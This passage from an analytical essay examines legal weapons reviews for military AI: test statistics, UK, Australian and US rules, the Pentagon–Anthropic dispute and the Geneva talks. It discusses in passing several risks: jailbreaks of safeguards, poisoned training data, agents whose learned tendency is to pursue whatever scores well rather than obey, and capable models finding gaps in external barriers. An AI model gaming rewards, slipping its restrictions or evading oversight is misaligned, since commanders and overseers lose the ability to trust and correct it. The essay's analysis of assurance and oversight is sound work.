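Like the ICRC, Goussac and Liivoja base the duty on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, but they read the article more broadly than Buchan, who finds in it only a duty to check a weapon shortly before fielding it. Goussac and Liivoja point out that its wording is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use, so it suits advisory software and systems whose behaviour changes after approval. Their reading fits AI better, since a duty to ensure respect for the law does not obviously end when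 a system enters service.

Reviews are insufficient because they can only apply existing law, not settle how much human involvement the law ought to require. Reviewers also struggle to foresee what an AI system will do, and its lawfulness often depends less on its design than on how a force uses it. Goussac and Liivoja therefore want reviewers to identify the conditions for lawful use instead of simply passing or failing a system.

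### Why ordinary test results fall short

Thousands of correct results are unlikely to be luck, although Buchan warns that, without a technical explanation, an opaque system's excellent record of telling combatants from civilians "may be more luck than judgement". The lack of an explanation matters more when a force wants to use the system in new conditions, because an explanation can help predict results that nobody has tested. For example, an engineer who knows why wind deflects a shell can calculate the effect of an untested wind.

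Learning systems are most likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions. Their training data may be incomplete, biased or artificial, and a system that learned to recognise lorries from summer photographs may miss them in snow. An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Buchan's example is someone altering a school bus's appearance so that a system classifies it as a military transport. Goussac and Liivoja add that manipulated training data may cause a system to misclassify targets in ways that ordinary tests would not reveal.

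People can also get round the safeguards of general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in December 2025 that this was true of every system it had tested. But the safeguards were improving, as the time its testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

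Test results also go out of date, because even a frozen system can become less accurate as the world around it changes. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use because conditions have shifted or enemies have adapted.

Finally, the developer usually holds most of the evidence, and even a reviewer who is given it may lack the technical knowledge to interpret it. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, published by the British trade body techUK, describes an American case from February 2026. The US military faced losing access to an Anthropic system embedded across its operations and had no independent way to evaluate the system's behaviour. Anthropic said that current systems were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the government disagreed. According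 to techUK, they had no shared basis for settling the dispute.

### How many clean trials

Testing can still establish a good deal about an opaque system. Suppose the system makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of completing *n* trials without a serious error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true error rate were higher than 3/*n*, the system would complete *n* trials without a serious error less than 5% of the time, so after such a run testers say they have 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*.

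A hundred clean trials therefore support only the claim that the error rate is below 3%. To show that it is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 clean trials, as they would for a self-destructing mine. If they see one error, they need about 4,700 trials, and if they see two, about 6,300.

A system with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half the limit, would pass the test of 3,000 trials without an error only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 28,000. A reviewer who insisted on this evidence would push engineers to make systems far more reliable than the stated limit requires, which is the kind of pressure that people who hope the law will improve AI have in mind.

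But the law does not specify what limit the reviewer should insist on. Sari and Evans (2026) note in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that there is no agreement on whether the "high level of certainty" a commander may need about a target means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. If these figures were the share of targets a system identifies correctly, supporting 0.72 would take ten trials without an error, and supporting 0.98 would take about 150.

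### When the field differs from the test

The 3/*n* limit holds only if the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use. Testers rarely have such a sample. They may, for example, run 100 trials at each of 30 sites and find no errors. If the errors depend entirely on the site, perhaps because one town's delivery vans look like army lorries, repeating a trial at the same site adds no information. The testers then have only 30 independent results, which support a limit of about 10%.

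The mix of conditions matters as much. Suppose 2,970 of the 3,000 clean trials took place in dry weather and 30 in rain. The limit of one in a thousand then holds for a force that operates in rain 1% of the time. If the force moves to a region where it rains half the time, the same results are compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%, because 30 clean trials cannot rule out a rate of almost 10% in rain. The testers have no limit for snow, which they did not test, or for a hostile opponent, who does not choose situations at random and will repeat whatever trick works.

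More trials help only if they cover the right conditions. The British Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) states that testing an AI component in every foreseeable operating condition is infeasible. It adds that such testing is no substitute for sound development, so regulators also want evidence of how engineers built the system. Simulation can supply thousands of cheap trials, but an AI system may respond to features of artificial data that a person would not notice.

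### Two hundred steps

An AI agent makes many decisions in one task, so small error rates add up. If each step is 99.9% reliable and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a 200-step task is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. To reduce it to 1%, each step would have to be 99.995% reliable. Testers would need about 60,000 error-free steps, or 300 complete tasks, to show this.

Real agents do not follow this formula exactly. An agent may correct an error or base every later step on it. Many errors also have no legal importance, such as a misspelt place name in a summary, while a wrong digit in a target's coordinates could kill someone. For a reviewer, having testers run complete tasks and count the harmful outcomes therefore makes more sense than multiplying error rates for single steps.

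A force can also reduce the number of steps that can lead to an attack. If only three of the 200 can, the chance of an error in one of those three is about 0.3%. But an earlier mistake may carry through to them, for instance if the agent has confused two people with the same name. An officer who checks the three steps may catch the mistake, but only by looking at the underlying evidence. Sari and Evans point out that such checks slow the work to human speed, which calls into question the point of using the system.

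### The armed vehicle and its conditions

A reviewer can turn uneven test results into conditions of approval. Buchan's armed unmanned vehicle, for example, is accurate at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurate at high speed on unstable ground in bad weather. Buchan gives no figures, but suppose that at up to 10 kilometres an hour, on firm ground and in clear weather, the vehicle made no mistakes in 3,000 encounters with civilians. Suppose also that at 40 kilometres an hour, on rough ground and in rain, it mistook 60 out of 1,000 civilians for combatants.

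High or low speed, firm or rough ground, and clear or wet weather make eight combinations, and these tests cover two of them. Nobody knows how the vehicle performs at low speed in rain. Testing the other six combinations as thoroughly as the best one would take another 18,000 encounters, whereas a condition that forbids them requires no tests of accuracy there. A reviewer short of time or money will usually prefer the condition, which might cover these points:

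| What it limits | Possible condition | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No firing above 10 kilometres an hour | A lock on the gun linked to the speedometer |
| Place | Only firm ground in a mapped area | Satellite positioning, which an enemy may jam |
| Weather | No firing in rain, fog or snow | A sensor or the commander |
| Targets | Only positions that have opened fire | The targeting software, which testers must check |
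| Supervision | An operator watches and can stop the gun | A radio link, with the gun locked if the link fails |

The checklist Buchan proposes for commanders works only if they read it and follow it under fire, when a crew has good reason to speed up. A lock on the gun doesn't depend on the commander remembering the condition, and it still works if rain starts in the middle of a patrol. Without a lock, people have to know the limits. Buchan quotes the report of a 2023 expert meeting at which participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions, threats and command arrangements for which a reviewer had approved a weapon.

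These conditions may still leave too much risk. The 3,000 encounters without an error cannot rule out a true error rate just under one in a thousand. At that rate, a vehicle that met 200 civilians on a patrol would have an 18% chance of mistaking at least one for a combatant. A careful reviewer might also exclude inhabited areas, or require the operator to approve each shot.

Every condition also makes the vehicle less useful. At 10 kilometres an hour it is an easy target and cannot keep up with other vehicles. Sari and Evans warn that when lawyers discover such limits late, a ministry may have to choose between paying for a redesign, abandoning the system and applying the law loosely. A manufacturer that expects strict conditions has a commercial reason to improve its vehicle's accuracy in rain. But the army could buy a remote-controlled vehicle instead.

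### What Australia asks for

In April 2024 Australia issued a revised guide to its weapons reviews. According to Copeland's account for the Lieber Institute, the first part covers definitions and responsibilities, the second takes legal officers through the traditional steps, and a new third part adds analysis for emerging technology, including autonomous weapons. Buchan quotes the guide as allowing a reviewer to find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations", a form of approval that suits the armed vehicle well.

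The third part builds on the functional step that Australia planned to try out. In Copeland's description of such a step, the reviewer identifies the targeting rules that apply to the software's task, the standard of compliance they require, and the settings in which the force will use the system. The reviewer then obtains performance data, assesses the legal risk in each setting and decides how much human control that setting needs. If a government were willing to set a numerical limit, it would belong in the standard of compliance.

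Australia also wants suppliers to consider the law earlier. Australian Defence Magazine reports that Copeland is promoting Lawful by Design, an initiative to bring humanitarian law into the first stages of development, and that companies will need to show in their tenders how they have identified and reduced legal risks. This could influence design more than a late review does, because a company that can't show this might lose the contract. But a well-written document may satisfy the buyer as easily as a better system. The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) raises a similar concern about the country's wider defence AI policy, which includes a commitment to legal reviews but reads "more like a statement of intent".

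### What the United Kingdom asks for

British rules go into more technical detail. The main document is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936, which covers everything from personnel software to autonomous systems. Its central idea is the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the AI is supposed to work. Testers must show that the AI performs acceptably throughout that domain, including at its edges, and behaves safely in conditions outside it.

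The directive also deals with several of the weaknesses in test evidence. Developers must keep training data separate from the data an independent team uses to check the result. After an update, testers must check old abilities as well as new ones, because retraining can make a model lose something it had learned. Once the system is in service, the armed forces must monitor its performance and check whether conditions still fall within the approved domain. If a supplier's evidence is inadequate, the ministry's own teams may have to provide what is missing. In some applications the uncertainty will be too great, and then "AI must not be adopted".

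In practice, this is softer than a legal veto. A cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and projects that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they manage the extra risk. The directive also suggests that where AI replaces a person, it may be enough to show that the risk is no greater than before. This gives testers a benchmark that the law does not provide, but to use it they would have to measure how often soldiers make the same mistake.

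It is also doubtful how much of these rules comes from the law on weapons. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics in the directive and only three on law, and find no mention of law in its passages on assurance, the work of showing that a system is dependable. They slightly overstate the separation between law and assurance, since a passage on dividing tasks between people and AI requires evidence that can support legal reviews. Still, most of the requirements would make sense to a ministry even without Article 36, because unreliable equipment harms the army that uses it.

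The Military Aviation Authority, whose concern is air safety, asks for similar controls. It recommends that early machine-learning systems in aircraft use models that stay fixed after training. It also suggests safety monitors, built with traditional methods, to keep the aircraft's overall behaviour within bounds. For drones that adapt in flight, it mentions manual overrides and kill switches as ways to make up for missing evidence.

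Putting this into practice has been slow. CSIS reports that the duty to monitor AI in service has not yet led to concrete contract terms. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, find that several factors limit both the supply of and demand for independent assurance services. But in November 2025, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre announced an online platform where suppliers can test their models against military tasks.

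The ministry's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, published as the second part of JSP 936, also proposes a system card, a structured record of an AI system, its models, its risks and its operating environment. The law firm Burges Salmon says the card should be a "single source of truth" about system-level risks, so a supplier cannot rely on a model's test scores alone. An American proposal, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), would similarly link all the relevant evidence to explicit claims about a system.

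A card for the armed vehicle could record the model version, the speeds and weather conditions under which testers tried it, and the errors they found. If the manufacturer replaced the model, the reviewer could see which results no longer applied. But the card is only as reliable as the tests, and somebody still has to decide whether the results satisfy the law. Sari and Evans note that the handbook's section on legal governance was still unpublished when they wrote.

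### Why frontier models are harder to judge

Trials and cards work best for a system with a narrow task, such as recognising vehicles. With the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, a reviewer would also want to know about dispositions, the tendencies that determine how a model acts in situations nobody has tested. Suppose two agents obey every order in 3,000 trials. Training has given one a stable tendency to follow orders, while the other tends to do whatever scores well, and following orders always scored well in these trials. Their results are identical, but they may act very differently the first time that following an order would score badly.

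A reviewer would need more than a count of outcomes to tell them apart. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models for worrying tendencies before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A military reviewer would want evidence from audits for the original approval, and evidence from monitoring and investigations to decide whether to reopen it. The report behind that page, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), examines how advances in AI could weaken each kind of oversight.

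The report draws on 25 expert interviews and considers how oversight could get worse in the future. Even the possibility matters to a reviewer, because an audit method that worked on one version of a model might not work on the next. After a major update, the reviewer would then have to check the method as well as the model.

A vendor might instead offer its training as evidence, but saying that it taught the model to obey its users and respect the law only describes what it tried to teach. The model may have learned only to do what scores well in training. Training on office tasks and civilian dilemmas would also support few conclusions about how the model would behave on a battlefield. Another reason for caution is that the institute found ways to bypass the safeguards in every system it tested, and those safeguards were meant to make the models behave as intended.

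For now, a reviewer could accept an audit of a model's dispositions as supporting evidence, but rarely as proof. Better ways of examining dispositions may emerge.

### Limits a reviewer can check from outside

External limits are easier to verify because they can be much simpler than the model they restrict. Suppose an agent searches intelligence files and proposes targets. The army can let it read two databases, block every other connection, stop it after 200 steps and leave all contact with weapons to an officer. Engineers can build these restrictions with conventional software, inspect the code and test each forbidden action. If the restrictions hold, they stop a forbidden action whether the agent attempts it because of a mistake, enemy tampering or a bad disposition.

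The barriers can also fail. A more capable model may find a gap that an earlier one missed, so testers would have to challenge the barriers again after every major update. No barrier corrects a bad choice among permitted actions. The agent could stay within its two databases and still propose the wrong person, and the officer might approve the proposal.

Reviewers can therefore reasonably demand fixed versions, narrow permissions, speed and area limits, human approval and a way to stop the system, and refuse systems that lack them. These limits are not enough if a force wants an agent to choose targets where civilians are present with no one checking. A reviewer who followed Buchan would then require direct human control or refuse approval. A demand for good dispositions is much harder to enforce, because a ministry has no accepted test for rejecting a model whose dispositions are bad, whereas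 it can write a speed limit into a contract and send back a vehicle that exceeds it.

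## What the United States asks for, and who is to have the control

Reviewers can check external limits on an AI system far more easily than its dispositions, but American policy has asked for both since June 2026. The United States makes this demand through policy because it has not joined Additional Protocol I and does not accept Article 36 as customary law.

Most of what the United States asks for is in two documents, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and a presidential memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows that people who ask for control can want quite different things.

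### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced that version in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive mainly addresses "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The term also covers civilian damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

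The directive requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". It does not require a person to approve each strike. On that wording, a commander could exercise judgement by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, and let the machine select the individual targets.

The requirements on limits are firmer. A weapon must finish its attacks within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for unanticipated behaviour. Before the weapon is fielded, they must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough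 to correct such behaviour. These requirements go further than the ban on indiscriminate weapons.

But the directive contains no failure rate. It gives a senior research official the job of overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't set any. It defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An engineer could build a mine to the figures in Amended Protocol II, but would have to ask someone what "acceptable" meant before building a drone to this directive.

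### Which weapons need a senior review

Autonomous weapons must pass a senior review twice unless they are exempt. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Each time, the officials verify seven points, only one of which is that a legal review is complete, so they could reject a weapon that the lawyers had approved. The lawyers must also give a preliminary opinion before formal development, while engineers can still change the design.

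The exemptions are wide, as some examples show:

| System | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| A drone that attacks any tank of a given model within an area | Senior review, twice |
| A drone intended only to attack a particular tank column that an operator has chosen | No senior review, because it is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a missile attack | No senior review |
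| A supervised system that defends an uncrewed vessel by attacking enemy drones | No senior review |
| Headquarters software that recommends targets to an officer | Nothing, unless it is part of a weapon system |
| An agent that attacks computer networks | Nothing, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities |

The two drones could have the same sensors and much the same software. An operator can select a column of tanks as a "specific target group", but not a model of tank. The second drone needs a senior review only if its makers also give it a mode for finding targets by itself. Commanders may not later use it that way without approval.

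The exemption for defensive weapons covers Phalanx and probably Patriot's automatic mode. It relies on a supervisor who can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had that power, so having a supervisor is weak evidence that anyone will intervene in time.

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The prospect of a review may have discouraged the services from proposing weapons that needed one, but it is at least as likely that the exemptions covered everything they wanted to field. Either way, the review had not yet sent any weapon back to be made more controllable.

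For AI agents, the directive's exclusions matter more than the review. The directive does not cover network attacks or targeting advice given at headquarters, two jobs that an army could give a general-purpose model without putting it inside a weapon. Air Force rules require a legal review of tools for network attacks, but American policy requires no weapons review of the targeting advice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

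### Updates and waivers

A modified weapon needs another senior review if it differs so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The difference may be in its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or in the countermeasures an enemy is likely to use. If a vendor replaced the underlying model, the weapon might need a new review, but officials would have to decide how large a difference counts as substantial.

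Testing has a lower threshold. After a weapon's first operational tests, any change calls for testing to check that critical safety features have not got worse. If the agent whose night-time errors quadrupled after an update were part of a weapon, its vendor might persuade officials that the earlier approval still held, but testers who followed this rule should catch the errors.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review by three officials. The waiver does not extend to the legal review, which a separate paragraph requires, so a rushed weapon would still need legal review.

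The directive is less secure because a deputy secretary approved it and later leaders can replace it, much as the Pentagon retreated from its 1% limit on cluster munition duds. Congress could make the requirements more durable by writing them into law, though presidents can sometimes waive statutory limits too.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. It directs agencies to ensure that every AI system they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design. Its scope is wider than that of any country's weapons review and covers the agents that Directive 3000.09 omits, including those that recommend targets, attack networks or order spare parts.

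The memorandum defines the four properties:

- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, in given conditions.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".
- **Steerability** is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
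- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor what a system does and what results, and to correct it when necessary.

Steerability is close to what researchers mean by alignment. A lock that stops an armed vehicle from firing above ten kilometres an hour does not make it more steerable, because the lock does not change how the software itself behaves. Robustness covers the situations for which reviewers have the least evidence. If a reviewer forbade a vehicle to fire in rain and its crew ignored the rule, a robust vehicle would still behave acceptably. On paper, these two definitions call for alignment research more directly than anything in the law on weapons. But they do not specify how steerable or robust a system must be, so an agency could accept a modest improvement and say it had complied.

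The memorandum orders agencies to give priority to research on technologies that enable the four properties. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for test and evaluation. Another group of officials had to plan advanced computing facilities, including an AI test range if money was available. Common test methods could give every AI manufacturer a standard to aim for, as published failure rates did for makers of mines. But the memorandum allows officials to classify the methods and calls for publication only "where appropriate".

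The Pentagon also had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and must then review it every year. In early December there was no public sign of a new version. The 2023 text is therefore the latest one available to a manufacturer without access to internal documents, even though the president has ordered its replacement.

The published memorandum doesn't name weapons reviews or the law of war. It requires AI to operate in accordance with "applicable laws", which include the law of war, and its introduction mentions minimising harm to civilians. But it emphasises protecting American troops and having tools that work when needed, and a commander would want the same four properties for those reasons even without knowing about Article 51(4). This weakens the claim that weapons law creates the demand for such agents, at least in the United States, which has the most money to spend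 on them.

### Pressure for speed

The same memorandum tells agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". It gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that those staff no longer lag behind the public. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the whole document as a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption. That reading gives too little weight to the assurance requirements, but it identifies a real conflict. Each new model makes some of the old test results obsolete, so an agency that adopts models as soon as they appear will always have the least evidence about the model it is using.

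The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use unmanned weapons faster. By July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).

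Under an internal memo of 30 November, the command is to start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". Hegseth justifies the command by arguing that cheap, mass-produced drones can defeat expensive older weapons. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation.

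A military can mass-produce drones without testing them less. If a realistic trial cost $1,000, the 3,000 trials needed to support an error rate below one in a thousand would cost $3 million, or $30 per drone for 100,000 identical drones. Frequent redesign is the greater obstacle, because a force that changes the software every few weeks may not have time to finish the trials. The new command would still have to follow Directive 3000.09, which applies to all combatant commands, but its leaders would have a strong reason to seek waivers and narrow readings of the rules.

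### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The wording conflicted with Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work. It still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the later appeals ruling quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

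On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

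The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them decide which lawful missions the armed forces carry out, and that a supplier should not have a veto. It has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It feared that Anthropic would go beyond contract terms and change the model itself. The appeals court held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

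Anthropic held that current AI systems were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and it did not want its products used for mass surveillance. In court it argued that the government was violating its rights to free speech and due process by punishing it for refusing to drop those limits. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes a contradiction that Anthropic also pointed to. The Pentagon wanted the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of imminent sabotage. The Pentagon could answer that it needed time to replace a product already embedded in its operations, and that this dependence was what worried it.

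The litigation has split because the government relied on two statutes. In California, District Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March, observing that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports. On 27 August she blocked it permanently, finding that the government had retaliated unlawfully and denied due process, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

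The other designation still stands. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it in April, citing "an active military conflict", and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The Pentagon had told the judges that the California ruling did not help Anthropic because the designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree.

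The Pentagon has not waited for the courts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and had begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use. If Anthropic wins, it may become eligible to sell to the Pentagon again, but no court has suggested that the Pentagon must buy from it.

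### Could a weapons review have settled it?

The California ruling concerned retaliation and procedure, and the Washington ruling concerned Hegseth's powers over the supply chain. Neither decided whether Claude was reliable enough for a weapon, though the Washington judges did discuss its unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." Judge Gregory Katsas was concerned that the model might not work as the government wanted. The judges treated this unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon distrust its supplier. A weapons reviewer would have to raise the same concern about the models that replaced Claude, whoever made them.

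A reviewer is better placed than a judge or a contract negotiator to assess reliability. Reviewers routinely assess whether a force can direct a weapon and limit its effects. They can see classified plans, order tests, and approve one use while refusing another. The buying state also has to reach its own conclusion. If it may not rely on a seller's assurance that a weapon is lawful, it has no more reason to treat the seller's doubts as final.

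But there was no weapon to review. A model without a military job has no expected use for a reviewer to judge, and the Pentagon denied planning the use that Anthropic feared. Anthropic's claim was also too broad for a single finding. Claude might be reliable enough to help an interceptor identify missiles over an empty sea but far too unreliable to select people as targets in a city, so a reviewer would have to test each use separately.

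Anthropic would also have had reason to doubt the result. American reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon, and their findings are classified. The vendor holds much of the evidence about the model and might be reluctant to give it to people it is suing. Independent testers trusted by both sides could supply the figures and leave the legal judgement to the reviewer. If the testers published even a summary, other companies could learn what standard the Pentagon applied.

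Even a trusted finding would settle only whether a use was lawful. A company may still refuse to sell for a lawful use, and it may want a larger margin of safety than the law requires. The surveillance half of the dispute falls under the US Constitution and privacy law, not the law on weapons.

The "any lawful use" policy nevertheless makes legal reviews more important. Anthropic's terms would have added a contractual check to the legal one on a reckless plan for an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's terms leave only the law, so someone in government has to determine what it allows for each use. Weapons reviewers do this for weapons, but American policy provides no weapons review for software that recommends targets, which leaves the decision to the lawyers who advise on each operation. A government that insists on any lawful use therefore has good reason to extend its reviews to such software.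 NSPM-11 orders new test methods but no change in what lawyers must review.

### Three demands called control

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "control" for three different demands. Commanders want to direct and stop their systems. Governments want systems that a vendor cannot switch off or alter. Some people also want systems that stay within certain limits even when users order otherwise. All three demands could apply to one system, such as an agent that searches intelligence files and proposes targets.

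Control by commanders means an officer can tell the agent to stop, search a smaller area or drop a name from its list, and the agent does so. Directive 3000.09 calls for this control in weapons, and NSPM-11 extends it to all AI. The law on weapons supports part of it, because people must be able to direct an attack at a military target, but militaries have an interest in all of it.

Freedom from vendor control means that the company that built the agent cannot disable it during a war or change it without permission. Under NSPM-11, agencies must secure this through contracts or other means, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of no more than a year. Some of the same terms would suit a weapons reviewer, who needs a fixed version and notice of every change. An agency can become independent of the vendor by keeping a copy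 of the model on its own servers, but that copy may still misread its orders. Independence can even make faults harder to correct, because the people who know the model best need approval to repair it.

Another kind of limit holds even against the user. For example, an agent might refuse an officer's request to put a hospital on the target list. Armed forces already accept such limits when the chain of command sets them. The lock on the armed vehicle's gun would stop a frightened crew from firing at high speed, and the directive requires protection against tampering by unauthorised people. The Pentagon rejects similar limits that a company sets against the government's wishes, even though the training behind both may be identical.

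It is not entirely clear whether NSPM-11 forbids refusals that a vendor trains into a model before delivery. It forbids companies to keep the capability to prevent a system's use, and a vendor could argue that it keeps none once the government has its own copy and knows what the model will refuse. The argument is reasonable, but a cautious company would hesitate to rely on it, because the appeals court accepted the fear of built-in refusals as grounds for excluding a supplier.

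Neither American document requires a system to refuse an unlawful order. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI, and the main test of a weapon under Directive 3000.09 is whether it does what its commander and operator intend. Giving commanders control therefore does not protect anyone from a commander who, like Martić at Zagreb, intends an unlawful attack.

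## What other states and the Geneva talks ask for

Almost every government that discusses autonomous weapons agrees that people must control them. But a state with strict reviews may field its weapons later than any rival that means something weaker by control or skips the tests that would establish it. The state might then give up its demand for controllable AI to keep up.

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the framework treaty whose Amended Protocol II contains rules on mines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

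### Who wants what

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, ban those that target people, and require human control over the rest. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC explains the second ban by saying it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC would also limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships, because the status of other objects can change. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be back in civilian service by the time the weapon strikes.

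A reviewer could check both rules by looking at the kinds of target a weapon is set to attack, which is easier than checking how well it assesses them. Engineers would also avoid the hardest problem, because an army whose drones may attack only tanks and warships doesn't need software that can tell fighters from civilians.

China's 2022 working paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and "unacceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five traits: it is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of circumstances or target, and evolves by learning from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what people expected. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, adding an off-switch is enough to make it acceptable. Few armies would want a weapon with all five traits, so China would give up little by banning them.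 Under China's standard for acceptable weapons, people must also be able to suspend them at any time, which the general ban on indiscriminate weapons doesn't require.

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that there was no convincing case for further restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the form of that control.

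The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea submitted a joint paper in 2022. It proposed principles and good practices for applying existing law, such as legal reviews, rigorous testing and operator training, but no new bans. All of these states except the United States are parties to Additional Protocol I, which already requires them to review new weapons.

States that agree on little else therefore support human control, but they disagree about who decides how much control is enough. Under Russia's position, a ministry could describe almost any arrangement as human control, so it would have little reason to pay for better technology.

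### What the draft text requires

A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from 2024 to 2026 on "a set of elements" for a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains wording the group had provisionally agreed on.

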